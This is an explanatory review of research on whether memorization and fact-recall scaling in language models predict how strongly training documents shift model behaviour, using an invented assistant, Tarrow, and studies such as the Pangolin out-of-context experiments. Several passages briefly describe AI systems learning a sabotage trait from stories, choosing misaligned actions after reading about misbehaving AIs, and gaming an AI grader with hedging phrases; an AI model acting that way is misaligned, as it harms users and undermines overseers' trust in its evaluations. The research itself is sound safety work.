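# Whether memorization and fact-learning scale trends predict disposition shifts in larger models

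## What separates a recalled fact from a learned disposition?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Its parameters are the internal numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them in small steps until the predictions fit a large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, which runs to billions for current models.

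Larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word and answer more questions about it correctly. It is less clear whether the same text also changes their behaviour more. The question now has practical importance because developers train models on invented articles and manuals that describe how an AI system behaves, hoping the finished system will behave that way. The web's many stories and commentaries about misbehaving machines could have a similar effect, though nobody wrote them for this purpose. A developer would like to know what either kind of text will do to a large model before paying to train it.

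### Training stages and small experiments

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the longest stage, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and similar sources. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of selected documents meant to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge. Post-training turned the text predictor into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Developers usually do safety training in this last stage.

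Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised data with general text and is shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. This phase is convenient for inserting documents because experimenters can start from an existing model and skip the pretraining run.

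Training the main 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Repeating a run like that for every change to the data would be too expensive, so the Olmo team made its development decisions on small models, even though such models can score no better than chance on some tasks. Small models are still a fairly good guide for some purposes. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 bodies of training text and found that ranking them by the performance of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better of two for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons.

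Forecasts over larger distances rely on a scale trend, meaning the way a measured quantity changes as model size, training data or both increase. The best-known trend concerns loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form, which in common notation reads

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the loss that remains however large both become, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small runs. Loss falls smoothly because both fractions shrink. Performance on particular tasks is less orderly: Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as little as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. For alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as people intend, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds no comparable law, and findings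 that point in different directions.

That gap makes memorization and recall attractive as stand-ins. Both are easy to score automatically at every model size. A behavioral tendency is harder to score, and the invented example below suggests why.

### Four tests of the same document

Suppose a developer is preparing an assistant called Tarrow and adds several thousand documents about it to the midtraining data. (The assistant, its documents and the test prompts are all invented.) The documents all describe one habit, that Tarrow admits uncertainty. One contains the sentence "When Tarrow is unsure of a date, a name or a figure, it admits the doubt before it answers." These documents are descriptions of the behaviour, whereas a demonstration would be an example of it, such as a transcript in which Tarrow hesitates over a date. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that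 documents with examples of a behaviour consistently worked better than documents that only described it, although the descriptive documents came from a smaller pool of text.

A model has memorized a training passage if it can reproduce the rest word for word when given the beginning. For example, a tester types "When Tarrow is unsure of a date, a name" and the model passes if it continues with the exact remaining words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this test and also measures the probability that the model produces the exact ending. An exact match can still be a guess, because some endings are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. On Wikipedia text, a 32-billion-parameter model reproduced unseen 10-token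 endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so a raw count at that length would overstate memorization considerably. The Tarrow test needs the same control, using equally plausible sentences that appear in no training document.

Fact recall means answering a question correctly from information read in training, when the question's wording did not appear there. The tester might ask, "Does Tarrow bluff when it doesn't know something?" A model can pass the memorization test and fail this one. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) notes that fitting the training text exactly does not imply that a model can extract the knowledge flexibly. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) say that a model has memorized if it remembers one exact sentence about Paris being the French capital, and has knowledge if it can use that fact in any wording.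 They generated biographies of fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and held back some sentence patterns for each person. They then tested the model on the same people using the held-back patterns. They also computed the best possible score for a model that knew only how common each birthplace or employer was overall, and counted only performance above that score as knowledge. A similar baseline for Tarrow might be awkwardly high, because a model that had not read the documents could guess that an assistant admits its doubts.

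There is no sharp border between a recalled fact and a learned disposition. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, defines memorization roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and states that no clear line separates memorization from generalization. Tests can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing the wording of the prompt and the expected answer.

To test whether the model acts on the description, the tester addresses it as Tarrow and asks what year a small town got its first printing press, after checking that the model does not know. The model passes if it says it is unsure before answering. The prompt does not mention uncertainty, so the behaviour must come from the training documents. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, study this ability to use information from training documents when it is absent from the prompt, which they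 call out-of-context reasoning. In their version, some documents say that a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, replies in German, and others name the company that makes it. The prompt mentions only the company's assistant and asks about the weather in English. The model passes if it replies in German.

Berglund and colleagues exclude an instruction in the prompt and a memorized training example with the identical question as sources of the same German reply. Either could produce it without the model turning a statement about a chatbot into behavior. Recalling a description turns out to be easier than acting on it. To act on Tarrow's description, the model has to connect it with the role it is now playing, detect that it lacks the answer, and change what it writes as a result.

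A disposition is broader still. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, defines it as a stable behavioural tendency that appears across diverse tasks, whatever the model's accuracy on them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Researchers already have a scoring guide for one such tendency, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge and is close to the reverse of Tarrow's tendency.

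The Tarrow documents cover only questions about dates, names and figures, so the tester gives the model a task that involves no question and appears in none of the documents. For example, the model might have to merge two hospital rotas in which "M. Okafor" and "Maria Okafor" have overlapping shifts. It passes if it points out that it cannot tell whether these are one person or two, instead of silently picking an answer. One success would prove little, so the tester needs many such situations and a comparison model of the same size without the documents. The tester also needs some rotas with no ambiguity, where a model with the intended disposition should just finish the job.

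Even when a test uses the right situations, the grading can go wrong. Sadasivan tried to train habits such as acknowledging uncertainty into models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters, and an early evaluation of one model showed a gain of 33.9 points. The model had learned to use hedging phrases, and the AI system grading its answers had credited them whether or not they were appropriate. Under identical grading conditions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original scored 12.39.

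Other experiments include unfamiliar situations by design. *Story Imprinting* (2026) checks whether an assistant that learned a sabotage trait from stories displays it in twelve scenarios absent from those stories, with 60 conversations per scenario in each version of the test. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues compare familiar with unfamiliar situations. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them questions that offer an AI system an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated documents about AI systems in similar scenarios for 2,671 "matched" questions, but not for 1,503 "unmatched" ones based on textbooks. Documents about well-behaved systems cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the unmatched ones. Documents about misbehaving systems raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the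 matched questions but left it at 40% on the unmatched ones. Without the unmatched questions, both sets of documents would have appeared to change the models' general conduct. The unmatched questions still concern AI safety and use the two-option format, so they are a milder test than the rota.

Percentages are a poor unit for comparing such shifts between models that start from different rates. A common alternative is the log-odds shift, which is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. The odds of a behaviour are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. A rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.4 nats, while a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.7. The reduction that Tice and colleagues measured was 2.1 nats on the matched questions and 2.3 on the unmatched ones, so the full effect carried over to the unmatched questions.

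A good recall score does not guarantee that a model has learned the corresponding disposition. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes two versions of a model that knew and endorsed a fictional charter about equally well in conversation, but one followed it in 90% of test decisions and the other in 13%.

### What each view predicts for larger models

On one view, the influence of documents on behaviour grows with model size. A larger model takes more from each passage, and what it takes includes expectations about conduct as well as facts. This view has two versions with different consequences for forecasting. If dispositions behave like recalled facts, a fixed set of documents should shift behaviour in step with recall, and a developer could measure the one to forecast the other. If they are generalizations, the shift also depends on the ability to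 apply what the model recalls. Roughly,

P(act) = P(recall) × P(apply, given recall)

and the second factor can follow a curve of its own. It may sit near zero in small models and climb only after recall has almost reached its ceiling. For an easy habit, such as replying in a language the model already speaks, it might be high early on, and behaviour would then follow recall after all. Baines and colleagues report one result that would fit a low second factor: midtraining left the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model unchanged at every amount they tried. A failure to learn the documents would produce the same behavioural result.

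The opposing view is that scale causes dilution, in which a fixed set of documents loses influence as the other training data grows or the model's existing expectations strengthen. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same number of documents makes up a smaller share of it. A larger model may also have a firmer prior, meaning the expectations it has before training on the inserted documents. If it has learned how AI assistants talk from millions of pages, a few thousand about Tarrow may not change its behaviour much. On this view, the effect on behaviour shrinks with scale, possibly even while recall improves, because a model can accurately report the documents' claims about Tarrow and still behave like the assistants described in the rest of its training data.

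The table illustrates these predictions with invented numbers. Each shift is the percentage-point increase in how often the model admits uncertainty when it should, compared with a model of the same size without the documents.

| Parameters | Fact recall | Shift if dispositions behave like recalled facts | Shift if they are generalizations | Shift under dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 20 | 2 | 20 |
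| 10 billion | 80% | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 100 billion | 95% | 38 | 57 | 5 |

A developer who assumed a fixed ratio between recall and behaviour would forecast 38 points for the largest model, but the true figure would be 57 if the disposition is a generalization and 5 if dilution dominates.

Berglund and colleagues note that a larger and more varied training set could make out-of-context reasoning harder, because the relevant document is harder to retrieve, or easier, because the model builds a richer picture of the world. Both can be true at once. Model size and corpus size tend to grow together, and they may have opposite effects. An experiment that enlarges only the model can show the gains from model size but miss some of the dilution from added text, and one that enlarges only the corpus can do the reverse.

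Finding that recall and behaviour both rise with model size would not show that one predicts the other. Any two quantities that rise across the same four model sizes have a perfect rank correlation, so arithmetic skill would match the behavioural shift as well as recall of the Tarrow documents does. The evidence would be stronger if, at a single model size, the document sets that models recall better also shifted their behaviour more, though another factor, such as more varied wording in the documents, could raise both. The most direct test is to fit the relation between recall and behaviour on small models, predict the shift for a larger model before training it, and check whether that prediction is more accurate than one based on model size alone. This test cannot be done with small models alone because, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, only further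 experiments at a larger scale can verify that a result carries over.

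## How do memorization and fact recall change with model size?

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorization is log-linear in model size, meaning that it rises by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that larger models memorize more, but the amount differs greatly between model families. Fact recall also rises with size, though it depends on different features of the training text.

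### Exact continuations

Carlini and colleagues tested memorization using endings of 50 tokens, about 25 words, with each model generating the most probable token at every step. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points, and a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly (R² of 99.8%).

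Larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't memorized, which could explain some of this rise. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, and its score did not grow with size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's 40% therefore reflects memorization.

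However, the sample overrepresented heavily repeated passages, which are so rare that a random draw would have contained too few to study. Carlini and colleagues sorted passages into bands by their number of copies in the training data and drew 1,000 from each band at each passage length. Passages with 724 to 861 copies therefore had the same weight as passages with 6 to 8. In a uniform sample of the Pile, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of passages and the 125-million-parameter model 4%, even with prompts of 950 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model completed 2%.

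### Extending the line

With 40% at 1.3 billion parameters as the starting point, the memorized percentage M for a model with N parameters is

M(N) = 40 + 19 × log₁₀(N / 1.3 billion)

A 13-billion-parameter model is ten times as large, so the logarithm is 1 and the forecast is 59%. The table extends this line and a second line through the two uniform-sample results. The second line rises by only about 1.8 points per tenfold increase in model size.

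| Parameters | Sample weighted towards repeated text | Uniform sample, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21% | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 40% | 6% |
| 13 billion | 59% | 8% |
| 130 billion | 78% | 9% |
| 1.3 trillion | 97% | 11% |
| 13 trillion | 116% | 13% |

The table's values for models with 13 billion or more parameters are extrapolated. The weighted line crosses 100% at about 1.9 trillion parameters, so the true curve has to flatten before then. Its ceiling is probably below 100%, because some openings occur in the training data with several different endings and the model can produce only one. Among passages with 100 copies, 32.6% of the models' outputs appeared somewhere in the training data, but only 15.8% matched the ending that the test expected. The four GPT-Neo models lie between about 21% and 53% on the fitted line, and an S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle,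 so we can't tell from their results where the curve starts to flatten.

The sampling may also have helped make the line straight. Each band covers passages with about 1.2 times as many copies as the band before. If every tenfold increase in model size lets a model memorize passages from a fifth as many copies, the model gains the same number of bands each time, and the memorized share of this sample rises by the same number of points. A different mix of rare and repeated passages would give a different slope for the same models, so the 19 points are not a general rate at which models memorize text.

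### Duplication and training data

Within the GPT-Neo family, the chance of an exact continuation rose log-linearly with the number of copies of a passage in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. Longer prompts also raised the chance of an exact continuation. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the weighted sample after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450.

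Carlini and colleagues also tested 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on web text with and without duplicates. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original text, removing exact duplicates cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, possibly because the process missed some near-copies.

Across model families, training data can matter more than size. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. Memorization also rose with size within OPT, but its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the slightly different selection of text caused the gap.

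*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) repeated the comparison across 20 models in six families, using prompts and endings of 32 tokens each. The memorized share rose with size within families but differed by up to 100 times between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest share, at nearly 10%. In the OLMo 2 family, the number of memorized sequences in the sample rose from about 39,200 at 1 billion parameters to 96,300 at 32 billion, or 2.5 times as many for 32 times the parameters.

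Chen and colleagues also describe their trend as near-log-linear, but they plot both axes on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means memorization is multiplied by a constant factor each time model size grows by a given factor, whereas in the GPT-Neo trend it rises by a constant number of points. The two forms can look alike over a modest range of sizes but give very different forecasts far beyond it.

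Code and other highly regular text made up the largest part of what most of these models had memorized. Ordinary prose made up a larger share in larger models. In Pythia, another family trained on the Pile, it rose from 5.5% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter version. Articles about an AI system's conduct are ordinary prose, so memorization of them could increase faster with model size than the overall rate suggests.

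OLMo 3 models had a lower memorization rate than OLMo 2 models of the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training corpus, although the two corpora also differ in content. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of corpus size directly. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, assigning each a random number of copies from 0 to 256. The same number of copies produced less memorization in the larger corpus. Random assignment matters because passages that are often repeated on the web, such as software licences, may also be easier to learn.

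### How much a parameter can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so held 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits. They measured how many bits a model had stored by calculating how much it shortened the encoding of the strings. This number rose as they added strings and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete strings.

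Models trained on real text, which has patterns, mostly store individual passages until the data exceed their capacity. As the data grow further, the models store less about particular passages and predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalization. When the deduplicated training set was large enough, their models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages outside it.

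Current models are far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves an average of 0.002 bits of storage per token. Repeated passages can take up much more than that, but most others must take up almost nothing. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and this model is 400 times as large, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

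Other experiments give different constants. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) obtained 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, using random strings that appeared at very unequal frequencies. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), such estimates can depend on dataset size and training length. Linear growth of capacity with model size is better established than any particular number of bits per parameter.

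Exact continuation is a cruder measure than bits, and a small model that fails this test may still have learned something from the text. In some tests by Morris and colleagues, a simple check of the model's loss identified training passages almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, even though the model could not reproduce any of them. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found that the smaller one memorized less. The smaller model produced exact matches too rarely for a stable comparison, so the experimenters scored partial overlap instead. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also questions whether an exact 32-token match is a robust definition of memorization.

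### Learning speed and forgetting

Capacity matters little for a small set of documents in a huge corpus. How much the model learns from each reading matters more, and larger models learn more. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many passes over the data each needed to predict 90% of the training tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes, even when every model used the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment).

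Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with random strings of 100 bits, which suggests that better knowledge of language doesn't fully explain that speed. Their models needed fewer presentations to memorize strings introduced later in training, as if practice had made memorizing easier. The improvement followed the same curve at every model size but continued for longer in larger models. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings after a single presentation.

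Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by inserting a batch of new text once and then continuing with the ordinary training data. Accuracy on that batch dropped quickly, then settled at a floor that was higher in larger models. Their measure counts any correct next token, including those a model could predict without having seen the batch, so part of the higher floor may reflect better general prediction. Repeating the batch several times before resuming ordinary training raised the floor by about one percentage point, whereas spacing the repetitions out made almost no difference.

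Later work partly supports the idea that larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that smaller models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress when trained on a new kind of text, while larger ones kept more. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also concludes that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity, though most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

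Larger size does not guarantee retention, however. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a second set of strings, the models forgot the first set almost completely. *CapTrack* (2026), which studied abilities rather than text, found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting during post-training. Smaller models lost more in a few areas, most clearly in handling citations.

### Fact recall

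A fact usually appears in many documents with different wording, so the number of exact copies is a poor measure of how often a model has seen it in training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

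The count of relevant documents is approximate. In a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% were partly relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, but people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues then removed the relevant documents for a set of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had made it more accurate.

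For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose log-linearly with size (R² of 0.98), but the slope was so shallow that matching human accuracy would have taken more than 10¹⁸ parameters. Elsewhere the same paper mentions 10¹⁵, and such a wide gap is a reason to distrust both estimates as forecasts. Both still suggest that adding parameters is a very inefficient way to teach a model rare facts.

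Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references and checked more than 8,900 of them automatically. In simplified notation, their result is

recall = σ(a + b log N + c log f)

where N is the number of parameters, f is how well the training data cover the topic, the other letters are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve therefore has the bend that a straight line lacks. Size and coverage explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. As with exact text, forecasts are safer within a family than between families.

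In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much usable factual knowledge models store. They trained models on invented biographies and converted accuracy on names, birthdays, employers and other details into bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times. They estimated that a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

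When the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge that models stored fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

The invented Tarrow documents should come nowhere near these limits, since a single habit takes few bits to store and several thousand documents would present it several thousand times. Extra capacity is therefore a weak reason to expect a stronger effect in a larger model, and faster learning from each document is a better one.

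### Where exact text and usable facts diverge

Memorization and recall benefit from different kinds of repetition. *Physics of Language Models* describes an experiment that trained models on invented biographies, then on questions about some of the people, and tested them on questions about the others. Accuracy was 9.7% when each biography had appeared in a single fixed wording, and more than 96% when it had appeared in five different wordings with shuffled sentences. Mixing the practice questions into the original training raised single-wording accuracy to over 85%, so the format of the surrounding data also matters.

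A developer who writes several thousand differently worded documents about the same habit is therefore creating conditions that favour recall but not memorization. If the corpus is large and has few duplicates, the model might continue those documents word for word hardly more often than it would unseen text, even while answering questions about Tarrow correctly. A low memorization score would therefore not be a reason to expect a weak effect on behaviour.

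Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and estimated that the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the tested facts. They still failed to give 26–34% of the facts when answering directly. Letting them reason first reduced the failures to 11–12%. Scale improved storage more than retrieval, so a larger share of the errors in larger models involved facts they had stored.

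## Do larger models act more on behaviour that documents describe?

Berglund and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3, a family of models OpenAI released in 2020, were better at behaving like chatbots they had only read about. The share of test replies that matched the described behaviour rose from 10% in the smallest version to 37% in the largest. Even the smallest could learn to state what each chatbot did, so recall does not explain the difference. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) found a much smaller increase with size when the training data also contained examples that conflicted with the descriptions.

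### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a simple habit. Pangolin, for example, replies in German, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of whatever country the user names. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a small dataset that described these habits but contained no examples of them in use. In the test, the prompt gave a chatbot's name and a user's input, and the model had to write the reply. Each chatbot had 100 test inputs, and the overall score was the average accuracy across the seven.

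The first attempt failed. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% before training. Berglund and colleagues attribute even this small difference to errors in the automatic grading of one task.

They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After one pass over these, the same model scored 17%. Varied wording had a similar effect on recall in the experiments with invented biographies, so repetition in varied wording seems to help models both act on descriptions and recall facts.

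Accuracy rose again, to 37%, when the dataset also covered three extra chatbots with 50 demonstrations each. These demonstrations showed the chatbots behaving as described, but included none of the tested habits. Demonstrations without paraphrases had no measurable effect. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy only modestly, though that mixture still has a far higher share of descriptions than any pretraining corpus.

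In a harder version of the test, the prompt identified the chatbot only by a description, such as its maker's name, so the model had to combine information from two documents. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model scored highest, at 9%. Most of the successes came from the task of replying in German. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions, while scores on the other tasks were close to zero.

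### Where the growth comes from

The table gives the scores of the four GPT-3 models on each task in the easier version of the test, with the extra demonstrations. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Chatbot's habit | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed phrase | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
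| Gives a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Labels the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Picks out a name from a text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Replies in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |

The average rises steadily, but the tasks differ widely. Opposites and calling codes account for about 70% of the total rise, and two habits did not appear at any size. Surprisingly, the largest model almost never replied in German as Pangolin, even though it can write German and one of the extra chatbots demonstrated replying in French. Replying in German dominated the two-document test under a different prompt, so a zero in the table may reflect the prompt more than what the model learned.

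Berglund and colleagues tried seven prompt formats. Accuracy rose at every step in model size with five of them, although the largest model's score ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the format. They added a worked example from one of the extra chatbots to the prompt as a hint, but it made performance worse. They also repeated the experiment with ten tasks from an existing collection and found a similar trend.

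They also report that scores rise with size for LLaMA-1, but this evidence is weak because they tested only two sizes, and the average score across tasks was about 22% at 7 billion parameters and 23% at 13 billion. The larger model was better at repeating the fixed phrase (98% against 76%) but worse at giving opposites (31% against 51%).

A developer could draw the wrong conclusion from a small model in this experiment. The two smaller GPT-3 models both scored 0% on calling codes, which gave no reason to expect 60% at the largest size. A test of only the fixed phrase would have shown a habit already close to its ceiling.

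### Recalling a description and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could state a chatbot's habit in response to 50 prompts that did not appear in training. With enough training data, even the smallest models reached the best possible performance, though larger models needed less data to do so. With that much data, P(recall) is close to 1 at every size. Since P(act) = P(recall) × P(apply, given recall), nearly all of the growth in P(act) with model size then comes from P(apply, given recall).

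Recall predicts behaviour poorly once it reaches its ceiling, since the rate at which models acted on the same descriptions more than tripled between the smallest and largest models. Recall might predict behaviour better with less training data, where neither measure has levelled off.

The second factor also mixes two abilities. To act as Aardvark, a model has to connect the name with the description and know the calling code of Zimbabwe. A small model may fail only at the second step. Berglund and colleagues gave untrained models the same tasks with the description in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall it, and smaller models still did worse.

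Suppose a small model can do a task 30% of the time when the description is in the prompt, and a large model can do it 90% of the time. If both use a remembered description a third of the time, they will score 10% and 30%. The large model's score is three times as high, even though it is no more inclined to act on what it has read.

Berglund and colleagues found that models scored higher with the description in the prompt than without it, and that this gap widened between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. They found no consistent ratio between the two scores and suggested repeating the comparison with much larger models and less noise. Larger models did produce more of the described behaviour, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from a stronger response to the documents.

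The distinction matters less for a skill than for a disposition. A developer who wants a model to give calling codes will be happy with either kind of improvement. The Tarrow documents describe a habit that even a tiny model can put into words, by writing "I'm not sure". Recognising when to write it is harder, and a larger model may do that better for reasons unrelated to the documents.

Another of their experiments showed the same gap between recalling and acting. They gave the 175-billion-parameter model conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two fictitious news sources, with demonstrations that agreed more often with one source. The model learned to state the more reliable source's version, doing so in 98% of cases when that source was always right and 92% when it was right three times out of four. Early attempts to make the model act on that version were inconclusive.

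Descriptions can also influence a model during later training even if it scores low on acting on them at first. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 models, one set with the Pangolin descriptions and one without, and then used reinforcement learning on a prompt that asked Pangolin for a film review. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, the models trained on the descriptions replied in German 88% of the time, while the others never found the larger reward. In the ordinary test, a LLaMA-1 model of this size had replied in German only 9% of the time, so that test gave little indication of how the descriptions would affect further training.

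### Descriptions against demonstrations

Real training data often describe one kind of behaviour and demonstrate another. Meinke and Evans built small versions of this conflict. In their main test of model size, the models learned to write short profiles of teachers from different countries. About 80% of the teachers in the European examples were men and about 80% of those in the African examples were women, or the reverse in some runs. The training data also included statements about countries that had no examples, such as that almost all teachers in Italy are women. This conflicts with the examples from other European countries, which suggest that an Italian teacher is probably a man.

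They measured the effect as a log-odds shift between a model trained on the examples alone and one trained on the examples and the descriptions. In simplified notation,

shift = s × [ln(p₁/p₂ with descriptions) − ln(p₁/p₂ without descriptions)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers, here "Female" and "Male". The sign s is +1 if the descriptions favour the first answer and −1 if they favour the second, so a positive result always means that the model moved towards the descriptions. Meinke and Evans averaged this log-odds shift over the countries in each run and over eight runs. Because they read the probabilities directly, they could detect changes too small to show up in a handful of sampled replies.

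The table gives their results for descriptions added to demonstrations. The last column shows the probability of the described answer after each shift, assuming it was 20% before.

| Model | Parameters | Shift (nats) | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
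| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

A model that fully followed the descriptions would reach roughly 90%, a shift of 3.6 nats, so every model stayed closer to the examples or between the two. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its shift was only 0.21 nats greater. In Llama-2, a later family from Meta, the larger model shifted less. Shifts differed more between families than they did with size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model shifted four times as much as a GPT-3 model of nearly the same size.

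These shifts are also noisy. In a separate comparison, Meinke and Evans used only four runs of the largest GPT-3 model and found an average shift of 0.69 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.24. The dip at 1.3 billion parameters could easily be chance, and so could part of the rise after it. Meinke and Evans concluded that there was no clear scale trend.

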